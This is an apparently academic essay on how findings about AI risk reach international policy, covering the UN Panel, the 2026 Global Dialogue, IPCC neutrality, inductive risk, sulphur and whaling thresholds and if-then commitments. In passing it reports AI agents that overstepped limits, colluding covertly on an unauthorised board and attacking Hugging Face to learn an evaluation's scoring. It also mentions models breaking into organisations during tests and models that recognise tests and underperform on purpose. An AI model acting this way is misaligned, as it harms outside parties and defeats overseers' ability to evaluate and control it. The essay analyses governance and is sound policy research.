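The United States and the G77 agree on one finding, that poorer countries are falling behind in AI. Kratsios said so in New Delhi and proposed that those countries adopt American chips, models and data centres, paid for with loans from American agencies. The G77 called for technology transfer and affordable finance, under international frameworks that give developing countries a full say. Each side favours a remedy that serves its own interests, and further research on the gap would not settle which to choose.

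Before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others, including companies, academics and civil society groups, put safety first. This difference may not reflect a conflict of priorities, because respondents could choose both. The OECD's submission (2026) shows that the form listed seven themes and asked each respondent to pick at most four for urgent action. A theme's coming first in a group therefore probably means only that more respondents in that group picked it.

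Picking safety did not commit anyone to a particular policy either. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a civil society submission, supported its choice with the Safety Report's finding that evidence of AI harms is growing rapidly, then discussed the current reliance on voluntary measures. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, also picked safety, along with capacity-building and common approaches across countries. It left human rights and transparency unticked but proposed to discuss both under safety.

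The submissions came in before the UN Panel's report, so the speeches in Geneva are better evidence of how governments responded to it. Only one of the eight delegations that opened the government session on the second afternoon mentioned the Panel, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Roberto Viola of the European Commission, speaking for the EU, said that governance should rest on facts and evidence and that the Panel's preliminary findings had already contributed to the Dialogue. He did not say which findings he meant or what policies they supported.

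The other speakers talked mainly about their own circumstances. Rwanda's minister pointed out that a handful of wealthy countries hold over half the world's data centres, and called for infrastructure, skills and finance. Chad's minister said it offended human dignity for so few to control AI. Both points resemble the Panel's finding on the concentration of computing power. Indonesia's minister rejected uniform global rules and summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". None of the eight cited the finding that reliable methods of controlling AI are missing, though Germany's minister wanted AI to remain "a tool in human hands" and Thailand's asked whether countries could embrace AI while staying in control of it. The Panel's report was less than a week old, and ministers may have written their speeches before reading it. The United States sent a White House adviser,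 who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

Delegations from 163 countries took part in the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw convergence: the promise of AI for development if countries weigh it against the risks; the need to close divides in infrastructure and skills; the protection of human rights, especially children's; and the need for cooperation because nobody can govern AI alone. Loss of control is not on the list. A few governments made more practical proposals. In another United Nations transcript, Costa Rica suggested that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next Dialogue in 2027.

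There are signs of agreement on the findings themselves. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in late July at which participants said different forums were converging on the same risks, including lost jobs, biological threats and cyberattacks. They partly credited the Safety Report and the UN Panel for this. The participants were anonymous, so it is hard to know how far they spoke for governments, and some found the talk in Geneva too abstract to produce results.

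### Reactions to the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a harder test because the published evidence was about a particular event. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published their investigations. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation was scored.

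In the weeks that followed, people with access to this evidence came to very different conclusions. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit such evaluators too. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected guardrails and said, according to Axios, that the only one AI needs is a strong and smart president.

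These positions fit the speakers' interests fairly well. A coordinated slowdown might have left Meta behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and the President had promised voters and investors American leadership in AI. But the dispute is an imperfect test of how people read a single finding, because Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, so by September everyone was reacting to more than one incident. Most of the speakers were also company heads, who answer to shareholders, so their disagreements are only a rough guide to how states would behave.

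On 29 September, people who had disagreed about slowing down two weeks earlier did converge on some form of outside scrutiny. Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a White House accord under which the companies accept internal controls and an outside auditor. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court. The action threshold was low because an audit places little burden on a developer, and a voluntary promise to have one places even less. The accord did not require a slowdown, which would set back anyone trying to win a race.

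### Interests that change, and duties that come later

Sarewitz and Pielke's argument is strongest when the parties' interests stay fixed, but findings can change interests by changing what people expect to lose, as they did for DuPont. OpenAI may be a similar case. In 2025 Altman warned that too tight an approach could hold the United States back in the AI race, according to *UN Touts Panel for 'Human Control' of AI at Global Summit*, an AFP report from New Delhi in the Deccan Chronicle. In August 2026, after the attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September, according to Reuters, it called for mandatory national regulation. By then the company had more to lose by carrying on as before, and it also faced a Senate inquiry.

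The change was less sudden than those dates suggest. Altman told the New Delhi summit in February, five months before the attack, that the world urgently needed safeguards. A company may also support regulation because it expects to help write the rules. Still, OpenAI gave up training time, which a company is unlikely to do just for appearances.

States also tend to accept a finding before they accept a duty. With ozone the gap was two years, so states' silence about duties in Geneva need not be a refusal. Indonesia even proposed an order, "capacity before compliance". A country with few trained regulators and little computing power would find it expensive to check whether an AI system is safe. Training and equipment would lower that cost, which would lower the country's action threshold for a safety rule. If so, the governments that put capacity-building first were partly stating a condition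 for accepting such rules later.

However, Indonesia did not say which duties it would accept once it had the capacity, and accepting a finding places no burden on a government in the meantime. A lack of capacity also would not explain hesitation by the United States and China, which already have the experts and the computers. The rules that would do most to keep advanced AI under control would bind those two countries.

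## The case for informing policy without prescribing it

Sarewitz and Pielke argue that findings cannot determine which policy to adopt. If so, the experts who write an assessment can at least decline to recommend one. Supporters of the non-prescriptive rule believe rival governments will trust a report only if it recommends no policy. Once experts recommend a policy, every government that dislikes it has a motive to attack the findings behind it. If they recommend nothing, a government loses little by accepting the findings, because it can still decide for itself what to do.

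The early history of the IPCC supports this view. As Mahony recounts in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, during the first assessment, from 1988 to 1990, the IPCC was in effect where governments negotiated both the science and the politics of climate change, and one of its three working groups debated policy alternatives. Several developing countries objected to working out climate policy in a body where most participants came from richer countries. In 1990 governments set up a separate negotiating committee, which drafted the UN climate convention, and the IPCC then presented itself more firmly as a scientific body. The separation was partly a response to states that did not trust the IPCC as a place to negotiate policy.

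Informing policy without prescribing it has worked less well for AI so far. The UN Panel's mandate also included a promise not to prescribe policy, but the United States voted against appointing its members.

### Three versions of the rule

Under the IPCC's principles, its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", although authors may deal objectively with factors that bear on particular policies. In a later statement on its procedures, the IPCC (2010) described its goal as information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Neutrality is the harder standard to meet. If economists reported that one climate policy achieved the same emissions cuts as another at half the price, they would not be prescribing either policy, but supporters of the more expensive one would be unlikely to call the result neutral.

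Bengio and colleagues write that the Safety Report "does not make specific policy recommendations", which does not rule out general ones. They add that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any regulatory approach. Yet the volume opens with forewords by a British and an Indian minister. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls responsible openness of models, fair access to computing power and data, and international cooperation "essential". The restriction on recommendations does not apply to him, but his policy views appear before any of the report's findings.

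The UN General Assembly told the UN Panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The phrase was already in a June draft (United Nations, 2025) and was unchanged when the Assembly adopted the text in August. The UN Panel goes further, describing its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political".

None of these texts defines prescription, and governments disagree about where it begins. For the IPCC's 2001 report, scientists drew a diagram, later known as the "burning embers", that used blurred bands of colour to show the temperatures at which different harms would begin. They wanted to help governments judge for themselves what counted as dangerous climate change. According to Mahony, a US government reviewer objected that even implying the evidence could inform this judgement came too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the diagram showed the danger starting at too high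 a temperature. When scientists revised the chapter for the next assessment, an American reviewer found it almost "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to engage more closely with the 2°C target.

Mahony concludes that the boundary between informing policy and prescribing it has no universal definition and that the people involved have to keep negotiating it. If so, a government that dislikes a finding about AI can usually argue that it is prescriptive.

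### How authors keep the choice out of the text

One way to inform policy without prescribing it is to use terms with defined probabilities, such as the IPCC's "likely". A cautious government and a bold one can then compare the same probability with their own thresholds for action. The AI assessments give governments less to compare. For example, the UN Panel writes that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability.

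Authors can also set out options with their consequences. The best example in the UN Panel's report is a table on how much of an AI model its developer makes public. If the developer keeps the model private, outsiders have no control over it and the developer has the greatest ability to prevent misuse, though the Panel thinks even that is not enough. If the developer lets anyone download the finished model, outsiders gain some control, but the developer can do almost nothing about misuse. The Panel does not say which is better, so the table is useful both to governments that worry about depending on foreign companies and to those that worry about criminals.

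A third method is to describe a difficulty that policymakers face and leave it unresolved. Bengio and colleagues do this with what they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues do not say which mistake is worse. The UN Panel adopted the dilemma, but its executive summary mentions only the danger that the evidence will arrive too late. A later chapter says that governments deciding now lack sufficient scientific grounding, but it doesn't say what could go wrong as a result. Although the Panel makes no recommendation here, a minister who reads only the summary will find a reason to act quickly and none to wait.

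Finally, authors can write conditional statements of the form "if the aim is X, then Y". The table below puts one of the Panel's findings into three forms, using illustrative wording.

| Form | Sentence | What a government accepts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Leading AI systems are getting better at recognising tests. | A claim about the systems |
| Conditional | If a government wants to know how these systems behave in ordinary use, monitoring after release would supply evidence that earlier tests can miss. | That claim, and another about what monitoring can detect |
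| Recommendation | Governments should require developers to monitor their systems after release and report what they find. | Both claims, the aim, the cost, and the decision that developers should pay |

A government that opposes regulation could agree to the first two rows, but it would have to give up something it cares about to accept the third.

A conditional statement of the form "if the aim is X, then do Y" leaves governments free to choose only when they might reasonably reject the aim or pursue it in another way. The sentence "If the aim is to keep AI under human control, then developers must stop training more autonomous systems" is in effect a recommendation, because no government will renounce that aim. It also presents stopping as the only means. A more accurate version would say that stopping is one way to reduce the danger of losing control, and would give its drawbacks alongside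 those of the alternatives.

### Deciding how much evidence is enough

A deeper objection from philosophers is that scientists cannot leave all the value judgements to governments, because they have to make some themselves to reach a finding. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we demand stronger evidence that a drug is not toxic than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

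The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a panel is deciding whether to publish a warning that has probability *p* of being true. Let *M* be the loss if the panel omits a true warning, and *F* the loss if it publishes a false one. Publishing has the lower expected loss when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the panel should publish when *p* is above 50%. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%. If a false alarm is nine times as bad, perhaps because it would halt a valuable industry, the threshold rises to 90%. Experts who agree that *p* is 30% could therefore disagree about whether the warning belongs in the report. The formula resembles the action threshold from the decision rule, but here the experts apply their own values before any government has seen the text.

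This problem is called *inductive risk*. The philosopher Heather Douglas showed that it also arises earlier in research. Scientists who study the health effects of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, have to choose a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and decide whether to assume that there is a safe dose or that risk rises steadily from the smallest exposure. Their choices could burden industry needlessly if they overestimate the danger, or make people ill if they underestimate it.

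In 1956 Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists do not need to accept or reject anything. They can report the probability and let others decide what to do. The panel in the example would publish the 30%. Gregor Betz extended this reply in 2013 to cases where nobody can give a probability. Scientists can then weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, when a mistake is so unlikely that its consequences no longer matter. Betz's model was the IPCC's guidance to its authors. On his reading, experts who cannot agree on probabilities should give a range of possible values, or only an order of magnitude if they cannot agree on a range.

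Betz's critics doubt that hedging removes value judgments. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that IPCC authors still have to "translate" their claims. The chapter *Making Uncertainties Explicit* examines the choices behind the uncertainty estimate. Before reporting a probability of 30%, for example, someone has to decide that the methods used to produce it are good enough. The chapter concludes that Jeffrey's approach can succeed where such choices add little further uncertainty and where people are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the result.

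AI meets neither condition well. The UN Panel reports that some models may recognise a test and perform worse on purpose, and that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. Estimates of danger based on such tests could be far off in either direction. The press has also already misunderstood the Panel, reporting one of its descriptions as advice.

Betz's reply still works for some findings. Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 progress in AI could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Hardly anyone could dispute this, however serious they think mistakes would be. But it covers nearly every possible future, so a government can't use it to plan.

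Hedging also doesn't settle which true statements belong in the summary. The UN Panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. It could have written, just as accurately, that nobody has shown that such violations will lead to a catastrophe. The first statement suggests that developers should prove their systems safe, and the second that regulators should prove them dangerous. Betz's method can keep values out of individual sentences, but values can still influence which sentences authors choose. Including both statements would be an easy partial remedy.

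An assessment also makes a choice when it leaves out uncertain claims. According to Mahony, critics faulted the IPCC's fourth assessment for excluding more extreme and highly uncertain projections of sea-level rise. A later review of IPCC projections found a tendency to "err on the side of least drama". Officials in a coastal city would probably have wanted to know about a rise of several metres even if it was very unlikely. An AI panel that reported only what nobody could dispute would likewise fail to warn governments about severe but uncertain risks.

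### Mapping whole policies

In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) accept that facts and values are entangled and propose a different way to avoid prescription. Edenhofer is an economist who co-chaired the IPCC working group on limiting emissions, and Kowarsch is a philosopher. They compare researchers to map-makers and policymakers to navigators, and they want assessments to examine several complete policies side by side, with the aims, means, consequences and disputed value judgements behind each.

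They reject the common division of labour in which politicians set the aims and scientists work out the means, because people may change their minds about an aim when they see what it takes to achieve it. In their hypothetical example, governments want to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, and choose carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. Farmers then clear land to grow fuel crops on a large scale, which releases greenhouse gases and may make food more expensive. Governments then have to add food security to their aims, and may reconsider the 2°C target.

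In an assessment of this kind, researchers and affected groups first define the problem, including rival ways of seeing it. The researchers then trace the wanted and unwanted consequences of each policy. Public debate and the government's decision follow, outside the assessment. After the government acts, researchers study the policy's effects, and the next assessment starts from those findings. The experts need to agree only on the quality of the analysis of each policy, not on which policy is best. The IPCC has applied parts of this model. Its 2014 report on limiting emissions explored the implications of different levels of ambition without recommending one.

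A rough map for the missing methods of controlling AI, again with illustrative wording, might begin like this:

| Policy | What it puts first | What has to be true for it to work | Who pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the most autonomous systems until control methods exist | Avoiding a catastrophe, even at a high price | Rivals pause too, and researchers can find the methods without building such systems | Leading developers, and people who would have benefited from the systems |
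| Require outside checks before release | Keeping most of the benefits while limiting the danger | The checks work on systems that recognise a test, and no serious harm happens before release | Developers, through delay, and governments that need skilled examiners |
| Fund control research while development continues | Faster progress and its benefits | Researchers find the methods before a serious loss of control | Taxpayers now, and everyone if the research comes too late |

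The third column turns part of a political dispute into questions that researchers can study. For instance, the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so there is already evidence against the assumption that harm occurs only after release.

Such a map appeals to rival governments mainly because it can show where their preferred policies overlap. Edenhofer and Kowarsch suggest that people with different values may find they support the same action in a particular case, even though the deeper conflict remains. If two governments discovered through a shared map that they wanted the same control research for different reasons, the assessment would have contributed to their agreement, and the result would be closer to an agreed policy reading than an ordinary bargain is.

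### The limits of a map

Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that the work would be immense and that many governments would not want researchers to evaluate their policies. Some governments have strongly opposed studies of policies already in force. Even for climate, they found too few such studies. The problem is worse for AI, where there is little evidence on whether governance measures work. The UN Panel plans a brief on the effectiveness of these measures, which would be a first step towards filling in the third column.

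Whoever maps the policy options also decides which ones to include. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They want policymakers and other affected groups to help choose the options, though a well-organised AI company would presumably find it easier to take part than a poor country.

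The IPCC's experience shows how a map can influence governments without recommending anything. Many of the scenarios in its fifth assessment relied on burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, a technology that existed mostly in theory. Mahony reports that critics accused the modellers of telling policymakers what they wanted to hear, namely that their targets were still achievable. Since 2015 the technology has increasingly appeared in national policy scenarios, and Beck and Oomen argue that the IPCC has become a "corridor-maker" as well as a map-maker. The third policy in the AI table carries the same danger, since it depends on a control method that nobody has yet. Governments could come to treat the method as available because an official map included it.

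*Climate science advice and values*, a student thesis on the model, points out that mapping does not remove inductive risk either. Researchers still have to decide which consequences they know well enough to include.

### Where the UN Panel comes close to advice

The UN Panel listed options neutrally in its table on open models, but elsewhere in the preliminary report it favours some options over others. In the governance chapter, it writes that "a balanced approach" would combine binding law with voluntary commitments, technical standards and codes of ethics. Because nobody wants an unbalanced approach, a government that prefers purely voluntary measures, as the United States does for advanced models, will read this sentence as criticism of its policy, even though it is formally only a description. The Panel cites no study for the sentence, and since it calls the evidence on the effectiveness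 of such measures thin, it could hardly have shown that the mixture works better. It would have stayed closer to its mandate by describing what each measure can and cannot do.

The Panel then calls platforms where developers, governments and scientists can talk "critical". It describes the existing ones as thematic, partial and ad hoc, and says that "more sustained processes are needed". It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" that would complement the others. This wording is modest, since "one" and "complement" allow for alternatives. But the Panel is a UN body, and it does not weigh the disadvantages of a UN platform, such as slow decisions or an American refusal to take part. The United States had already accused the UN of overreach in AI, and could cite this passage in support.

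The strongest sentence comes at the end of the passage on AI agents, where the Panel writes that rules on liability, oversight and incident reports need to change so that we "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Elsewhere the Panel warns that the present gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. A reader could conclude from the two statements that developers should stop building the most advanced systems now. The Panel probably did not mean to call for that, since it proposes only better rules and preparation, but in that sentence it adopts an aim and sets no limit on what should be given up to achieve it.

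Other passages prescribe policy even more plainly. The Panel says that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. It argues against banning all use of generative AI by minors, because a ban would block useful applications in education and health and would not protect adults. On democracy, it says the "most urgent governance shift required" is to regulate how systems persuade people as well as what they produce. The Panel could have kept most of the content by stating the aim first. For example, "If governments want companies to bear more of the cost of unsafe systems, legal incentives are one means" would lose little except the advice.

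The members wrote this long report quickly, and most of its findings do not depend on these few sentences. The sentences still matter because the case for the rule is that it denies governments an excuse to dismiss the findings, and a hostile government could quote just one of these sentences as its excuse.

The non-prescriptive rule did not apply to António Guterres at the launch. As Secretary-General he holds a political office, and according to the Panel's disclaimer, its report does not represent the views of the United Nations. UN News reported that he warned that governments and the public will lose influence over AI if it keeps advancing without common rules, and then told governments "do not wait". He was arguing for a policy, which supporters of the rule would want a politician to do after the scientists have finished.

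But Guterres also presented his view as the Panel's. The United Nations (2026) press release for the launch quoted him as saying that the report's "message is clear" and that "the cost of waiting is rising". The Panel warned that evidence may come too late, but it did not estimate the cost of waiting or whether it is rising. In the same release Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, called the risks "too high", a judgement that depends on a threshold she did not state. Guterres had also recommended the Panel's members to the General Assembly, and the report suggests that a global AI fund he proposed "may help". A government that already distrusts the UN is unlikely to separate the Panel's findings from the Secretary-General's advice.

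## The case for agreeing in advance what each finding will trigger

By the time governments read a finding about AI, they usually know what they would lose from each possible response, and they can interpret the finding accordingly, however neutrally it is written. They could instead choose the response before they know the finding, by adopting a rule that ties a measured result to a stated action. When the result came in, they would only have to check whether it had crossed the threshold. Such a rule is easier to agree on in advance, just as two football teams can agree on the offside rule before a match far more easily than they can settle a disputed goal afterwards.

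A pre-agreed trigger has five parts. The parties have to choose what to measure, the value at which the rule applies, and who will do the measuring, preferably someone with nothing to gain from the result. They have to describe the action precisely enough that nobody can claim to have taken it while doing nothing. They also need a way to change the rule, because the first version will contain mistakes. The UN Panel's finding that reliable methods of control are lacking could not trigger anything as it stands, because it contains no measurement.

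### Sulphur cuts from a shared model

Sulphur from power stations and factories often comes down in another country, where it acidifies forest soils and lakes. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. They all complied, but the cut was the same for every country, regardless of where its sulphur landed or how much the ground there could absorb.

For the next agreement, negotiators relied on two pieces of science. One was the *critical load*, the largest amount of a pollutant that an ecosystem can receive without a greater risk of damage, which researchers mapped across Europe. The other was RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. It combined each country's emissions, the cost of reducing them and the routes pollution takes through the air. Amann, Cofala and colleagues (2004), in *The RAINS model*, report that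 negotiators became interested only when the model could start from an environmental target and find the cheapest set of national cuts that would reach it. Earlier versions calculated what a given set of cuts would achieve.

The target was to close 60% of the gap between the sulphur that fell in 1990 (*D*) and the critical load (*L*):

target = D − 0.6 × (D − L)

In an invented example, a forest that received 50 units and could tolerate 10 would have a target of 50 − 0.6 × 40, or 26. A lake that received 20 units and could also tolerate 10 would have a target of 14. The model calculated the cheapest way to meet such targets across the whole continent, so it gave countries different cuts, and each country could see the reason for its own. Most countries accepted these cuts as their obligations in the 1994 sulphur protocol.

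Negotiators, not the model, chose the 60%. They asked for a set of simulations, studied the results and asked for another, and they decided how ambitious to be and what costs they could accept. Amann and colleagues describe their attitude as "Let's put the facts on the table, we will fight about politics later."

This was only partly a case of agreeing in advance. The countries had agreed beforehand only on the method, which was to base future cuts on critical loads, and each saw its own figure before it signed. Agreeing on the method still narrowed the dispute, because a country that wanted a smaller cut had to argue for a weaker target across Europe, find a fault in the data, or openly decline its figure.

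Many delegates first worried about the model's uncertainties, then turned to the political assumptions behind the simulations. Amann and colleagues suggest that some delegates may have raised doubts only to delay a vote until they had more support at home. Amann's team built the model and wrote this account for its reviewers, so they had reason to present its influence favourably, but the protocol itself shows that governments used the results.

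### A catch limit for whales

The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission* (Hammond and Donovan, 2024) gives as one reason that the science was too uncertain to calculate safe catch limits with the methods then available. The Commission's scientists spent eight years developing a method that could do this, the Revised Management Procedure. It calculated a catch limit from catch records and survey counts, and they designed it to allow for errors in both.

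According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, the rules would ban hunting of any whale population below 54% of its pre-hunting size. Quotas would let populations grow to more than 70% of that size.

The Scientific Committee, with about a hundred members, backed the procedure unanimously, but the Commission declined to adopt it at its May 1993 meeting in Kyoto. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the committee, resigned and complained that the Commission had treated the committee's advice "with contempt". He pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium, because the Commission still had to settle whether whales could be killed humanely and who would monitor the whalers. A reader replied in The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, asking whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations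 to dominate the Commission and adding that nobody outside the committee had yet confirmed its simulations.

A year later the Commission accepted the procedure in principle but did not put it into use. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) listed what still had to happen first, including measures against misreported catches, better rules for surveys, and a way of keeping total catches within the limits. At least the concern about misreporting was justified, because Soviet whalers had falsified their catch records for decades, and catch limits do little if whalers lie about their catches. But the Commission was still discussing inspection in 2000, and it has never used the procedure to set a commercial quota.

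| Part of the rule | Sulphur | Whaling |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Sulphur deposits above the critical load | Size of a whale population compared with its size before hunting |
| Threshold | Close 60% of the gap | No catch below 54% |
| Who measures | Modellers at an international institute, partly with national data | The Commission's scientists, partly with whalers' records |
| Action | A cut for each country | A catch limit for each population |
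| How delegates could change it | Ask for new simulations before signing | Send it back for more work |
| If nobody agrees | Pollution continues | The ban on whaling continues |

### Why governments used one rule and shelved the other

Better science does not explain the difference. If anything, the whaling procedure dealt with uncertainty more thoroughly. The RAINS team could not run a standard uncertainty analysis in time for negotiations, and a single set of runs for a later version of the model would have taken decades of computing. Both Eastern and Western Europe trusted the Austrian institute, which was an advantage, but the whaling scientists also came from countries on both sides of their dispute, and they were unanimous.

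The countries in the sulphur talks broadly wanted less acid damage but disagreed about how much to pay for it. Most members of the Whaling Commission, by contrast, wanted no commercial whaling at all, however many whales there were. Britain, for instance, opposed all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples, according to the UK government's *The International Whaling Commission*. No whale count would have made such a government accept commercial whaling, so it had no reason to adopt a rule based on the number of whales.

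The outcome also depended on who gained from delay. The whaling ban remained in force while the talks dragged on, which suited the majority. In the sulphur talks, delay meant more damage to forests and lakes, and the countries that suffered it wanted a deal. AI development continues while governments talk. That suits the leading companies and, to some extent, the two states where they are based, so the governments whose consent matters most are under little pressure to agree.

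The usual argument for triggers is that parties will agree more easily if they do not yet know whom the rule will hurt. The sulphur case gives this argument little support, since every country knew what it emitted and could soon see how much it would have to cut. Countries negotiating over AI would not be much more uncertain, because everybody knows that a threshold for the most capable models would apply first to American and Chinese companies.

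### Experiments with known and unknown danger points

A trigger contains a number, and for AI nobody knows what the right number is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on how much such uncertainty affects cooperation. In it, 400 students at a German university played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, everyone in the group lost €15. Before buying chips, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

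The cheap chips alone came to 100, so a group could avoid the loss only if people bought expensive ones. When the players knew that the danger point was 150, eight of the ten groups succeeded, and the other two each failed because one player contributed far less than promised. Ten other groups knew the danger point but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and they all succeeded. Groups that knew only that the danger point lay between 100 and 200 proposed higher targets than the groups that knew it exactly, but contributed roughly half as many chips, about 77 on average. Across the two treatments with an unknown danger point, 16 of 20 groups made the loss certain, and the other four lost too when a spinning wheel picked the danger point.

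People pay when their own contribution clearly matters. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the last chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. If the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, worth €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also pays its buyer €0.05, so the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1. All ten players would be better off if they all bought enough chips, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

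By the same arithmetic, if the danger point lies in a range *W* chips wide, an expensive chip returns 15/*W* + 0.05 euros to its buyer once the pool has reached the range. This covers the chip's €1 price only if the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with 500 students, 100 for each of five ranges.

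| Danger point, in chips | What a €1 chip returns to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who contributed what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed about where the arithmetic predicted. In the range from 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance of escaping, but every group in the next range failed. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups. They should therefore not count as a second confirmation.

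One limitation is that these students played once and chose without seeing what the others did, while states watch each other for years. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a version with ten rounds and 240 people in groups of six. Groups that knew the danger point contributed $119 on average and those that did not contributed $101, a much smaller gap than in the earlier games. If the danger point had been $120 for everyone, 90% of the groups that knew it would have been safe, compared with 30% of those that did not. Halfway through, some groups learned that the danger point lay within a narrower range. A range within 30% of the middle value barely helped, while one within 10% raised the success rate to 70%. With only ten groups in each treatment, the higher success rate could have been chance,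 although the increase in contributions was statistically significant.

The players were also equals who faced the same costs, and they all knew the loss was real. Governments dealing with AI differ greatly in what they would have to give up, and some doubt the danger. Players cooperated without knowing how large the loss would be, but it was never below €10, so this finding applies only partly to AI. However, states can punish each other, which the students could not.

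An agreed threshold for AI would also differ from the danger point in these games, where students automatically lost €15 if they fell short. If governments set the threshold at some level of capability but suspect that the real danger lies further on, each may be tempted to go a little past it, and nothing happens to the first to do so unless the others respond. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where a danger point is too uncertain to deter anyone, a treaty has to include its own deterrent. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

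### Thresholds for AI

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in May 2024 to develop proposals for shared thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. They named two such capabilities: helping people obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. The United States signed. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. The proposals were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without any agreed thresholds. The Seoul statement had identified two capabilities worth measuring, but the other parts of a trigger were still missing.

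Sixteen companies made a more definite promise at the same summit. They would publish the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and, as the UK government reported, would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu among the companies. Each company was to set its own thresholds, with advice from governments where appropriate.

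Such promises are called *if-then commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the "if" is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, a capability he calls a tripwire. The developer may then release the model only in a form from which a determined user could not extract that help, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should neither release nor keep the model. His follow-up paper covers other candidate tripwires (Karnofsky, 2024).

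Karnofsky argues that people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never can accept the same commitment. The first group expects it to bring in safeguards shortly, and the second expects to pay for little more than tests. The decision rule used earlier for two states supports him. Let *q* be the probability that a model reaches the tripwire while the agreement lasts, and *h* the probability of harm once it does. With *H*, *e* and *C* standing as before for the size of the harm, the share the action prevents and its cost, the value of signing is

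q × (h × e × H − C)

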